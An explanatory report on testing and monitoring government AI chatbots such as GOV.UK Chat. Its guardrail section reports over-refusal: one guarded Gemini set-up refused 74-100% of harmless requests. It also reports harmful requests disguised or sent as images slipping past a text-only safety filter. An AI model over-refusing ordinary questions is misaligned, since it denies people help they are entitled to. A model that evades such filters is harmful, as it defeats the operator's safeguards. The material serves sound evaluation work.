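All these guarantees assume that future questions and answers resemble the labelled ones, and small changes can break that assumption. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers kept the same threshold but reworded the prompt. The error rate was 7.8% with a more formal prompt, below the 10% limit, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked the model to reason. Setting a new threshold using labelled examples from the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, and a few hundred examples were enough.

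Thresholds set on one set of questions can fail on another. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the allowed limit. The system exceeded that limit in 14 of 16 such tests. A method that kept adjusting its threshold did no better, although it coped well with gradual change. That method also needs to know whether each released answer was right, which a public service rarely finds out.

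Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. It uses labelled examples to set a deletion threshold, which is supposed to ensure that, in a chosen share of answers, every remaining claim is true. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 but the answers came from a smaller open model, the share could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled examples could bring the share back to the target, but it left many more answers empty. The guarantee counts an empty answer as correct, so a service could meet its target without giving users any information.

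A government chatbot faces such changes all the time. Demand in the GOV.UK Chat trials was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. A threshold based on those questions might not hold in the week after a minister announces a new childcare grant. Replacing the language model can also invalidate the threshold, and GDS has designed its system to allow such upgrades.

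Changes to documents can also make existing labels wrong. If a fee rises from £100 to £124, an example that counts "£100" as correct is now wrong, and a threshold based on it will favour the old answer. The operator has to correct the affected labels before calculating a new threshold. For systems whose retrieval or tools change, *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) proposes a way to estimate when the old examples are becoming a poor guide, but it does not claim that the original guarantee still holds after the change.

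Recalibration does not solve the problem of attackers, who can study the service after the operator has set the threshold and choose questions that get past it. Their questions are therefore never exchangeable with the labelled examples.

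## How is the service tested before the public uses it?

Before launch, a team can test a chatbot's parts one at a time, run prepared questions through the whole system, ask experts to read the answers, have people attack the system, and let a limited number of real users try it. Each kind of test finds faults that the others miss. Automated tests usually come first because a team can repeat them with little effort after every change.

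GDS has tested GOV.UK Chat in all of these ways. After early trials showed problems with accuracy and safety, its data scientists set six criteria:

- **Groundedness:** answers strictly follow the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** answers address the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** every fact matches GOV.UK.
- **Factual completeness:** answers include all the necessary details.
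- **Reliability:** the chatbot performs consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content.

The team wanted each change to improve at least one criterion without making any other worse. This rule is sensible because a change can easily improve one criterion at the expense of another, such as by raising accuracy but lowering the answer rate.

### Testing the parts one at a time

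The main measure of a search system is its recall, the share of the needed passages that it finds. Suppose the childcare question needs two passages, one with the application steps and one with the rule about confirming details every three months. If the search returns eight passages, including the application steps but not the rule, its recall is 50%. Its precision, the share of returned passages that are relevant, is one in eight. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends starting with recall. Models are fairly good at ignoring irrelevant passages, but they can't use a passage they never receive.

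To test the router, the team labels a set of questions with the right action and counts how often the router chooses it. Overall accuracy can be high even if the router often fails on a less common type of question. If 900 of 1,000 test questions are ordinary and 100 ask for personal advice, a router that handles every ordinary question correctly but mishandles half the requests for advice is still 95% accurate. The team should count errors separately for each type of question. For a filter, it needs both the miss rate and the false alarm rate. GDS used standard measures of this kind for GOV.UK Chat's components but has not published the results.

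These tests can find faults that correct answers hide. IMDA points out that a chatbot may answer correctly even when its search returns irrelevant documents. The answer probably came from the model's training, so users would get wrong answers only after the relevant rule changed.

Component tests also help locate the cause of a known fault. MARO, the system for Korean policy reports, was tested alongside a plain retrieval system. In about half of the plain system's false refusals, the search had found at least one passage with relevant evidence. Khoeurn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the problem to the plain system's strict instruction to refuse, which a better search would not fix.

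Good components do not guarantee good answers, though. Within the same amount of text, the plain system's search found 56% of the evidence passages and MARO's found 52%, but MARO gave more complete answers.

### Questions with ideal answers

To test the whole stack, a team needs questions with ideal answers. A grader splits both the ideal answer and the chatbot's answer into separate claims and compares them. For example, the ideal answer on free childcare might contain four facts: set up an account, receive a code, give it to the provider, and confirm every three months. If the chatbot makes five claims and three match, 60% of its claims are right and its answer is 75% complete.

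IMDA suggests that correctness may matter more than completeness in a question-answering service, because users can ask for more. This doesn't always work for benefits, because a parent who has never heard of the three-month confirmation will not know to ask about it.

CitizenQuery-UK, from *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, is the largest test set for British government services described in this report. It has 22,066 questions and ideal answers based on 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model wrote both, imitating the style of online forums and the concerns of invented people of different ages, incomes and parts of the UK. The researchers keep part of the set private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

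Eleven models answered the questions without any GOV.UK pages to read. The score combined correctness and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Most answers were better than these averages suggest. GPT-5.2, for instance, had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the average down. A public service has to find out whether those answers concerned library cards or disability benefits, which the average doesn't show.

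The test set also has limits. Three people checked a sample of only 100 questions, and the ideal answers go out of date when GOV.UK changes. The researchers are working on regular updates. An operator could use the set to compare models but would still need its own questions, with answers experts have checked against the current pages.

Questions that the service should not answer need a different method. GovTech's tool, described in *Know Or Not* (2025), generates questions from a collection of documents, removes the information needed to answer each one, and checks whether the model abstains. GovTech used it to build tests on four areas of Singapore policy, including 135 questions on immigration and 112 on pensions. The method saves people from inventing unanswerable questions, but it works only if no other document contains the missing fact, which somebody would have to check on a site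 as repetitive as GOV.UK.

Prepared questions mostly test for problems their writers expected, and they are poor at finding rare ones. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA estimates. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of triggering such a failure even once is only 63%.

### When a language model does the grading

Most teams can't have people grade thousands of answers after every change, so they use LLM judges. According to IMDA, these judges can give inconsistent verdicts, favour longer answers and have the same weaknesses they are supposed to detect.

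The CitizenQuery results give some reason to doubt the judge's scores. Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the ideal answers. To give them an average score of 0.87, the judge must have found at least 77% of their claims supported by the much shorter ideal answers. Either many claims repeated the same facts or the judge, a small Llama model, was lenient. However, the researchers report that its scores agreed closely with human marks when they checked.

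The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had trouble with a judge when it tested a prototype chatbot that uses NIST cybersecurity publications to answer staff questions. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) built. The team had a language model write test questions and ideal answers, but most were too vague, so staff selected and revised about 100 by hand.

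An LLM judge then scored the chatbot's responses, and people marked a very small subset. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.79. Correlation measures whether marks rise and fall together, not whether they are equal, so a judge that always gave 0.2 too much would still have a perfect correlation of 1. NIST's judge often gave 0.2 to empty responses. The team concluded that automatic grading is useful during development but cannot yet replace rigorous human assessment.

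NIST also ran the chatbot's model on its own computers and restricted access to trusted users on its internal network, partly to reduce the risk of attacks. The system checks each answer against the retrieved passages before showing it, but the same model writes and checks the answer, so it may repeat its mistakes. The team acknowledged that invented answers could still get through. It considered this a minimal risk for NIST researchers, who can recognise an error and look up the cited page, but a greater one for a wider audience. Someone applying for a benefit for the first time lacks the researchers' expertise and their reasons to be suspicious.

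In June 2025, NIST's NCCoE chatbot team still listed testing before any public release as future work. The original draft of its report compared the chatbot with two commercial ones on a single question. NIST revised the draft in July to show the chatbot's advantages over a general one more clearly, according to *Development of an Internal-Use NCCoE Chatbot* (NIST, 2025). The NCCoE's project page still describes the chatbot as an internal tool.

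### Checking the judge against experts

Experts can check a judge by grading a random sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The team then needs to measure separately how often the judge approves answers the experts consider right and how often it approves answers they consider wrong. The overall rate of agreement is a poor measure because, if 90% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts 90% of the time.

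With these rates, the team can correct the judge's score. Suppose the judge approves 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and approves 90% of all answers. If a is the true accuracy, then

0.98a + 0.40(1 − a) = 0.90

which gives a = 0.50 / 0.58, or about 86%. The judge has made the service look four points better than it is. The sample must include enough wrong answers to estimate the 40% reliably, so the experts should grade extra answers that the judge rejected and some on difficult topics, then weight the results to match the full set.

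Experts also disagree with each other. When six people reviewed answers about Korean policy for Khoeurn and colleagues, pairs of reviewers gave the same mark for correctness, on a scale of 0, 1 and 2, only 51% of the time. The LLM judge matched the reviewers' marks 66% of the time. On whether the systems had properly refused unanswerable questions, the judge agreed with the reviewers in only 45 of 80 cases, while a simple rule that looked for a standard refusal phrase in a short answer agreed in 67. Ordinary code can therefore grade more accurately than an LLM when the thing to detect has a fixed form.

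### How the scoring can change the winner

The same researchers compared MARO with the plain retrieval system under several scoring protocols, which differed in the questions, runs, models and material given to the judge. The table shows MARO's average lead in correctness on the scale from 0 to 2. A negative number means the plain system did better.

| Scoring protocol | MARO's lead |
|---|---|
| First run, all 100 questions | +0.150 |
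| Three runs, all 100 questions | +0.060 |
| Three runs, only the 90 answerable questions | +0.141 |
| Three runs, judge no longer sees the systems' sources and internal steps | −0.010 |
| Three runs, a different model writes the answers | −0.118 |
| First run, human reviewers | +0.117 |

Only MARO's lead on answerable questions was statistically distinguishable from zero. A developer who stopped after the first run would have reported a lead 2.5 times the three-run average. Leaving out the ten unanswerable questions helps MARO because the plain system earned full marks on them by correctly refusing to answer.

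The judge could even score identical answers differently. Khoeurn and colleagues gave it the same 100 MARO answers twice, once with the record of an internal check and once without it. The check had not changed the wording of the answers. The judge gave 95 of them the same mark for correctness both times, but it scored the other five higher when the record was included.

MARO's answers were more complete under every protocol, including the human review. However, two simplified versions improved completeness about as much with less than a third of the input text. A government choosing between two suppliers' chatbots should therefore set the scoring protocol before it sees any results, run each system several times, and report correctness, completeness and refusals separately. It should also hide from the judge which system produced each answer and how.

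### Expert review and red teaming

Experts can catch problems that comparison with an ideal answer misses. An answer can repeat a rule correctly but leave out the exception that matters to the person asking, and the ideal answer itself can be wrong. Experts can also judge how much harm a mistake would do. At GDS, content designers and subject specialists from several departments review GOV.UK Chat's answers. The team found that reading the answers, not just the scores, was essential to improving the service.

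Red teamers can adapt to what the chatbot does, unlike a fixed test set. They can build up a request over several messages or try an odd wording that no test author thought of. GDS carried out red teaming with the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute. IMDA recommends choosing testers to suit the aim, including attack specialists, subject experts and ordinary users. IMDA also includes harmless but confusing messages in red teaming. For example, a welfare adviser might ask about a claimant whose partner moves in halfway through a claim.

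Red teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it would happen in normal use, because the testers are looking for it. Results from automated sets of attack prompts are easier to compare over time. GovTech's Litmus service gives Singapore's agencies 1,600 prompts meant to provoke unsafe, embarrassing or inappropriate responses, with a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. Harmful specialised advice, or output that could mislead citizens, requires investigation even if it occurs only once.

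### Which layer made the refusal?

When a service refuses a harmful request during testing, the team needs to know whether a filter or the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show that combining the two in one result can be badly misleading. They placed WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. The filter returned a fixed message whenever it blocked a request, so the researchers could count its refusals exactly and count the model's separately.

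The filter's share of the refusals depended on what it received:

- When the requests arrived as images of text, the filter received only a harmless placeholder and blocked nothing. Its share was 0%.
- When it received disguised requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30, and the model refused another 34 to 44. Its share was 41–45%.
- When the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, it blocked 98. Its share was 99%, but a real service never receives that plain request.

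In another comparison, two services with different filters were each given 100 harmful requests. One service refused all 100, and its filter made 99 of those refusals. The other refused 91, but its filter made none of them.

A filter's benefit can be smaller than the share of requests it blocks, because the model might have refused some of those requests anyway. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised requests but reduced successful attacks by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no filter.

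The practical test is therefore to run the stack with and without each layer, on the same questions:

benefit = harmful requests answered without the layer − harmful requests answered with it

cost = ordinary questions refused with the layer − ordinary questions refused without it

A team could measure a filter's effect in an afternoon by testing the service with and without it. In an invented example, the filter blocks 60 of 200 harmful requests, the model refuses 130 and the service answers 10. With the filter off, the model refuses 45 of the 60 requests the filter had blocked, so the service now answers 25. The filter therefore prevents 15 harmful answers. If the service also refuses 20 of 500 ordinary questions with the filter and 12 without it, the filter causes 8 extra refusals.

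The drawbacks of guardrails matter as much as their benefits. In tests with Google's Gemini models, Zhang and colleagues found that the set-up that looked safest also refused 74–100% of harmless requests.

Teams should run each version several times, because a model's answers vary. They should also try removing layers in pairs. If two filters catch the same requests, removing either one changes nothing, and a team that removed only one at a time might conclude that it could safely remove both.

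### GOV.UK Chat's two pilots

Prepared questions tend to be clearer than what people type, so a service also needs trials with real users. The Government Digital Service ran a pilot on the web and then a smaller, four-week pilot in the GOV.UK app.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
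| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Other research | 99 usability tests with five timed tasks each, and 15 people's week-long diaries | Observation of 12 people, and a study of answer speeds with 144 |

The web pilot showed that clarifying questions were needed. People who write tests might easily have missed this, because they know what they mean to ask. Pilots are less useful for finding wrong answers, since users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong.

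GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90%. Subject experts and automated tools grade the answers against all the standards of published GOV.UK content, so a partial answer can fail. The reported accuracy figure therefore combines two of the six criteria, accuracy and completeness.

If the 90% comes from the 1,338 questions in the app pilot, the sampling error is only about 1.6 percentage points either way. The size of the improvement is harder to judge because GDS has not said whether the two figures come from the same questions, graders and rules. The Korean results show how much such choices can matter. GDS also says that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but it does not name those assistants or give their scores.

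GDS has not published the test questions, the ideal answers or the level of agreement between judges and experts. Apart from the 88% answer rate, it has not published separate results for the six criteria. The most important omission is how serious the wrong answers are, because services with the same 90% score could be very different. Among 1,000 answers, the 100 that fall short could be 99 that omit a minor detail and one that gives a wrong deadline, or 50 of each.

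In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. These percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, so they probably come from the 45 responses in the table. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 59–84% for usefulness and 50–77% for satisfaction.

The scores are also close to those from the first test, with hundreds of invited users in late 2023. Nearly 70% found that version useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). There is little sign that higher accuracy made users happier, though the groups were different and the app's answers were slow. These results suggest that satisfaction is a poor substitute for checking whether answers are right.

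The app testers joined through Apple's TestFlight, so the pilot left out people with Android phones and probably many who are less comfortable with technology. The quiet release in March 2026, seven weeks before the official launch, partly filled this gap. It let the team observe the chatbot in real conditions before publicity brought in more users (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat launches*, 2026).

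### An illustrative release test for a benefits chatbot

The following test is an illustration, not a published standard. It assumes that the chatbot explains benefits but cannot change a claim, and that a pilot has already supplied real questions.

The operator first defines three levels of error. A severe error could cost someone money, make them miss a deadline or put them in danger. Examples are telling an eligible person that they don't qualify, or giving the wrong date for an appeal. A moderate error, such as naming the wrong form, wastes time. A minor error, such as an awkward explanation, does not count towards the limits.

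IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before testing so that nobody can move it after seeing the results. It suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a broad one. These numbers are enough to cover a topic but not to show that severe errors are rare. A service that makes no severe errors on 50 questions could still have a true error rate of almost 6%. The groups of test questions below are therefore larger. If the service stays within the number of failures allowed, the operator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below the limit, provided the test questions resemble future ones.

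| Question group | Questions | Type of failure | Limit on true rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions from the pilot | 630 | Severe error | 1% | 2 |
| | | Moderate error | 5% | 22 |
| | | False refusal | 2% | 6 |
| Deadlines, amounts, eligibility and appeals | 630 | Severe error | 1% | 2 |
| Legitimate questions about abuse, addiction, self-harm or fraud | 300 | False refusal | 5% | 8 |
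| Questions the documents cannot answer | 200 | Invented answer | 5% | 4 |
| Known attacks | 300 | Harmful answer | 1% | 0 |

The sensitive questions have their own limit because a service could do well on average and still turn away people in trouble. Their limit is looser because a 2% limit would allow only one false refusal in 300 questions, and even a good service could easily have more. An operator with more sensitive questions should tighten the limit. The limit for known attacks applies only to attacks like those in the set, so red teamers should also spend several days looking for new ones.

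Two experts grade every answer in the first two groups independently, and a third settles disagreements. At five minutes per answer, the two experts need about 210 hours in total. An LLM judge can help with the other groups once the team has checked its grades against those of experts. The team also runs the test with each filter switched off, and removes or loosens any filter that turns away ordinary users without stopping anything harmful.

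This test is strict enough that a service with a true severe error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still fail on the second group about six times in ten, because it would usually make more than two severe errors in 630 answers. Fewer good services would fail with a larger sample, but the test would take more expert time. Erring towards delay seems right for benefits, because a wrongly delayed launch leaves people with the website they already have.

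The team investigates every severe error, even if the service passes. If the service fails, the team fixes the cause and repeats the test with new questions, because a service adjusted to the old ones may pass them without improving on anything else. The old questions remain useful for checking that later changes don't bring the same errors back.

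## What must be watched after launch, and who answers for mistakes?

A chatbot that passes its release test can start giving wrong answers even if nobody changes its code. The set of pages GOV.UK Chat draws on changes daily, according to GDS's transparency record. The ideal answers used to score its tests therefore have to be updated regularly. Users also start asking about things that no test covered.

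Suppliers also replace their models. The record lists the exact version GOV.UK Chat used, a May 2025 release of Claude Sonnet 4. Staying on one version prevents unannounced changes, but suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. In Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, Elena Simperl of the Open Data Institute, a British research body, warns governments against long contracts for models that are only temporarily ahead. An operator that follows this advice will change models more often, and so will have to retest more often.

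Staff can also cause errors by editing a prompt. The Open Data Institute found that giving models examples to follow, a common way to improve answers, made their responses about government services shorter and less accurate. Changes to refusal rules are hard for outsiders to see. America.gov's reply about the 2020 election changed within a day of launch, and people noticed because they asked the same question twice.

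### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading AI chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. These were AI companies' general-purpose chatbots, not government services. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and asylum support.

Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few answers were clearly inconsistent over time. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) found that chatbots gave misinformation about false claims even after the charity had published articles about them, so publishing a correction does not guarantee the answers will change.

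Language models generate text partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers even when nothing in the system has changed. To detect a real change, an operator can ask an important question 20 times each week and count the wrong answers. If the count rises from one to eight between one week and the next, chance is an unlikely explanation. Answers from a service with a controlled corpus should vary less than those from a general chatbot, but New York's MyCity chatbot also gave different answers to the same question.

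### A monitoring loop

A public service could monitor its chatbot in five steps:

1. The software records the question, the retrieved passages, the versions of the model and prompt, each layer's verdict, and the answer or refusal.
2. Automatic checks flag suspicious cases, such as an answer that the passages don't seem to support or a sudden rise in refusals on one topic.
3. Staff review the flagged cases and a random sample of the others, including refusals.
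4. They find the cause of each mistake and correct the page, the prompt or the filter.
5. They add the case to the test set and rerun the tests before releasing the change.

The fourth step depends on the first. Suppose the chatbot gives last year's fee. If the retrieved passage contains the old fee, the department has to correct its page, but if it contains the new one, the fault lies with the model or its prompt. Without a record of the passage, staff have to guess the cause, and asking the question again may not help because someone may have corrected the page in the meantime.

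The Government Digital Service (GDS) rules out fixes aimed at specific questions, because GOV.UK Chat covers too many topics for them to work. This is sensible for most errors, since a special instruction about one fee would itself go out of date. GDS's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes a tool the team has for generating answers with the chatbot and comparing them with the expected ones.

### Why reviewing flagged cases is not enough

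Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers and the automatic checks flag 300. Staff read all 300 and find that 120 are wrong. They know that 40% of the flags were justified, but they don't know how many wrong answers the checks missed. The table shows two services that would look identical to these reviewers.

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 300 flagged | 120 | 120 |
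| Wrong answers among the 9,700 not flagged | 30 | 480 |
| All wrong answers | 150 | 600 |
| Share of wrong answers that the checks missed | 20% | 80% |

Staff have to read a random sample of unflagged answers to estimate how many wrong answers the checks miss, because reading more flagged cases would not help. If they read 500 and find 10 wrong, the estimated error rate among unflagged answers is 2%, or about 194 of the 9,700. The checks would then have missed about 194 of 314 wrong answers, or 62%. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be from about 44% to 75%.

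At five minutes per answer, reviewing the sample would take one person about 42 hours. A national service can spare that much staff time, but the sample would probably not reveal an error that occurs once in 10,000 answers. Staff should therefore read extra answers about deadlines, amounts and eligibility, and give users an easy way to report mistakes.

Staff need to review a separate random sample of refusals. If they look only for bad answers, they may keep making the filters stricter without noticing how many people the filters turn away.

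### What GDS discloses about live monitoring

GOV.UK Chat has automated monitoring that flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review. The Government Digital Service (GDS) also analyses conversation logs to decide what to improve. GDS's *govuk-chat-monitoring* lists a separate tool that identifies "unintended responses", but the tool's code is private. GDS has not published how many answers the monitoring flags, how many errors it misses, or whether staff also read a random sample of live answers. In the web pilot, staff scored 419 whole conversations as well as individual answers, according to GDS, so the team has experience of reviewing on roughly the scale needed.

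According to the transparency record, GDS keeps logs for 12 months that include the questions, the answers and details of the language model's individual responses. Only AI team members with permission can read the logs, and the administration system logs their access. The record doesn't mention whether GDS also keeps the retrieved passages.

The logs leave out questions that the pattern check rejects, so staff cannot review those questions later to find out how many were false alarms. Counting rejections for each pattern would let staff notice a sudden rise without storing anyone's words.

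### How long to keep the logs

People tell a benefits chatbot about illness, debt and family breakdown, and removing names does not always make these stories anonymous. According to GDS's privacy notice, the service links conversations to a code from the user's GOV.UK login, which lets people continue a conversation later and helps GDS investigate malicious use. GDS does not sell the data or share it for marketing, but will hand it over if ordered to by a court. In the United States, text that staff type into an AI tool may be a public record that anyone can request, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Generative AI and Health Departments* (2025).

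GDS keeps conversations for a year to study performance over time and find problems that its own tests missed. This helps with services that have annual deadlines, because staff can compare this January's tax questions with last January's. Keeping conversations also preserves evidence of mistakes. If a parent discovers a wrong answer about childcare the next term, after clearing the conversation from their phone, they can still ask GDS for a copy of their data.

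Another British government assistant, on trial with businesses, keeps transcripts for 90 days and removes identifying details within 30, according to its *Privacy policy AI assistant trial*. This limits the damage from a leak, but if a user complains after four months, the transcript will be gone. A reasonable compromise would be to remove identifying details early, keep conversations for the full year under tight access, and rewrite the most useful cases for the test set.

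### Massachusetts's assistant for state employees

Massachusetts faced a dispute over similar questions in 2026, though its assistant serves state employees rather than the public. In February the state announced a ChatGPT-based assistant for nearly 40,000 executive-branch employees, according to the Massachusetts Governor's Office (*Governor Healey Announces Massachusetts to Become First State to Deploy ChatGPT*, 2026). A separate chatbot at the Registry of Motor Vehicles answers the public's questions and had handled more than 200,000 inquiries, CommonWealth Beacon reported.

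Residents' data is a concern because employees may type benefits or tax records into the staff assistant. Jason Snyder, the state's technology secretary, said that the state's contract with OpenAI forbids the company to train models on the data, and that managers cannot see employees' prompts. In Action Network's *Tell Gov. Healey*, campaigners objected that the state had not released the contract. *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October, after several AI hacking incidents, the state still maintained that the data was safe and advocates still had concerns.

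Outsiders have little evidence to settle the argument. A reporter asked for records on 40 uses of AI across the state government, including the staff assistant. The state withheld all details of 31, along with technical logs that could have confirmed its claims about data handling, according to The Shoestring's *Massachusetts’ AI program is more than meets the eye* (2026). None of the nine entries it released listed a privacy impact assessment, although some of the tools process Social Security numbers or Medicaid data. This does not show that any data leaked. GDS, by comparison, lists a completed data protection assessment in GOV.UK Chat's public record.

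In Massachusetts, staff review the logs only through legal and administrative processes, according to the state's *Enterprise AI Assistant FAQs for State Employees*. This protects employees from surveillance, but it rules out the routine sampling described above. The state instead relies on each employee to check the output, and an employee who misses an error may pass it on to a resident.

Another of the state's tools summarises phone calls about food benefits, and a caseworker can correct the summary before saving it. The state keeps the summary but not the full transcript. That leaves less sensitive material for anyone to steal or demand, but if a claimant later disputes the summary, nobody can compare it with the conversation.

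### When to fall back or shut down

An operator should decide in advance under what conditions it will restrict the chatbot or switch it off, because staff will be reluctant to do so during a crisis. The following rules are examples.

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A filter or the model stops responding | Show ordinary search results, never an unchecked answer |
| The chatbot gives a wrong deadline or denies a real entitlement | Switch off that topic and link to the official page until a fix passes the tests |
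| Errors rise after a change of model or prompt | Return to the previous version |
| A user is in danger or needs a decision about their own case | Offer a person who can help |
| One user sees another's data, or serious errors continue with no known cause | Switch off the chatbot |

Search is a good fallback for a service like GOV.UK Chat because the website works without a language model. Human advisers are harder to provide, and offering to transfer someone to one doesn't help if the office is closed at night. The chatbot should therefore give the opening hours and, where needed, an emergency number.

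Operators have differed in how quickly they shut down faulty chatbots. In January 2024 an updated customer chatbot at the parcel company DPD swore at a customer and criticised the company, and DPD disabled the AI part of it. New York kept its MyCity chatbot online for almost two years after journalists exposed its false answers. A wrong answer about housing law is harder to notice than DPD's embarrassing failure because it looks like any other answer, so it is more important to write down which errors count as serious. GDS has not published the conditions under which it would switch GOV.UK Chat off.

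### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

The Government Digital Service (GDS) requires users to accept terms that state, "You are responsible for checking the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers". The links under each answer make checking easier, but a warning doesn't ensure that people check. In early tests, some users trusted the GOV.UK name too much or believed that they would spot any mistake. After GDS redesigned the opening messages, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, according to its *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). The Open Data Institute's research also suggests that people tend to follow wrong automated advice because they miss the signs of an error or trust the system more than themselves, as Computer Weekly reports.

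The best-known ruling on this question is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket, but linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

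In a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The ruling is compatible with the one against Air Canada, because Moffatt lost money by relying on the airline's account of its own rules, whereas nobody acted on the false claim about Walters. A government chatbot that explains the government's own rules is closer to Air Canada's.

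Neither ruling binds courts in Britain, and suing a government can be harder than suing an airline. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy employee lost six months of disability payments after relying on outdated advice from government staff. The US Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. Someone who loses a federal benefit because of America.gov could face the same obstacle. In Britain, a person can complain to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which can recommend compensation for poor administration but cannot order it.

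The operator should bear most of the responsibility, whatever the terms of use. It chooses the pages, model and filters, and it can correct an error for everyone, while a user can at best catch errors in the answers they receive. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* similarly argues that the service has already selected and combined the information, and that adding links does not turn the answer back into a list of search results.

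### Public records and legal duties

The British government requires its departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. KBY Technologies' *58% of the UK Government's New AI Tools Use Large Language Models* counted 161 records in December 2026, 38 of them added that year. GOV.UK Chat's record names the director of products and services as the senior responsible owner, so there is an identifiable official to hold to account. But it lists no route of appeal, on the grounds that the tool makes no decisions, even though a parent who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer can lose as much as one who receives a wrong decision.

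The record can also mislead if nobody updates it. In June 2026, after the public launch, it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The government could require an updated record whenever a service changes its model, audience or powers.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 set rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum protections, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless they grant a waiver. The definition would cover a chatbot that helps decide who receives benefits, but probably not one that only explains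 them. America.gov's planned move into applications could therefore bring new duties. The memorandum is executive policy, which a president can change without Congress, and it does not cover states or cities.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which applies from 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require the chatbot's answers to be correct.

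The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, which under Annex III of the Act include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. A chatbot that summarises the rules is probably not high-risk, but one that assesses a claimant's own circumstances could be. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them, suspend them if they present a risk, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. GOV.UK Chat's 12-month retention period would meet that minimum if the Act applied to it, but the business assistant's 90 days would not. The original text also set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems that assess eligibility for benefits.
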